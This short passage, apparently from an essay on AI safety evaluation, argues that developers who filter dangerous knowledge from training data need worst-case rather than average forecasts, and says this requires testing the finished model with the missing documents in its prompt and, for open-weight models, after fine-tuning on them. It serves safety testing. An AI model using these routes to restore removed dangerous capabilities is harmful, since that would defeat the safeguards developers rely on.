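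The consequences of a wrong forecast also differ. If a forecast for Irish land deeds is wrong, some users get bad answers. If a developer wrongly predicts that a dangerous capability is gone, they may release the model without other safeguards. To make that decision, the developer needs to know the most the model might still be able to do, which an average forecast doesn't show. Finding out requires testing the finished model on realistic tasks, both with the missing documents in its prompt and, for an open-weight model, after further training on them.
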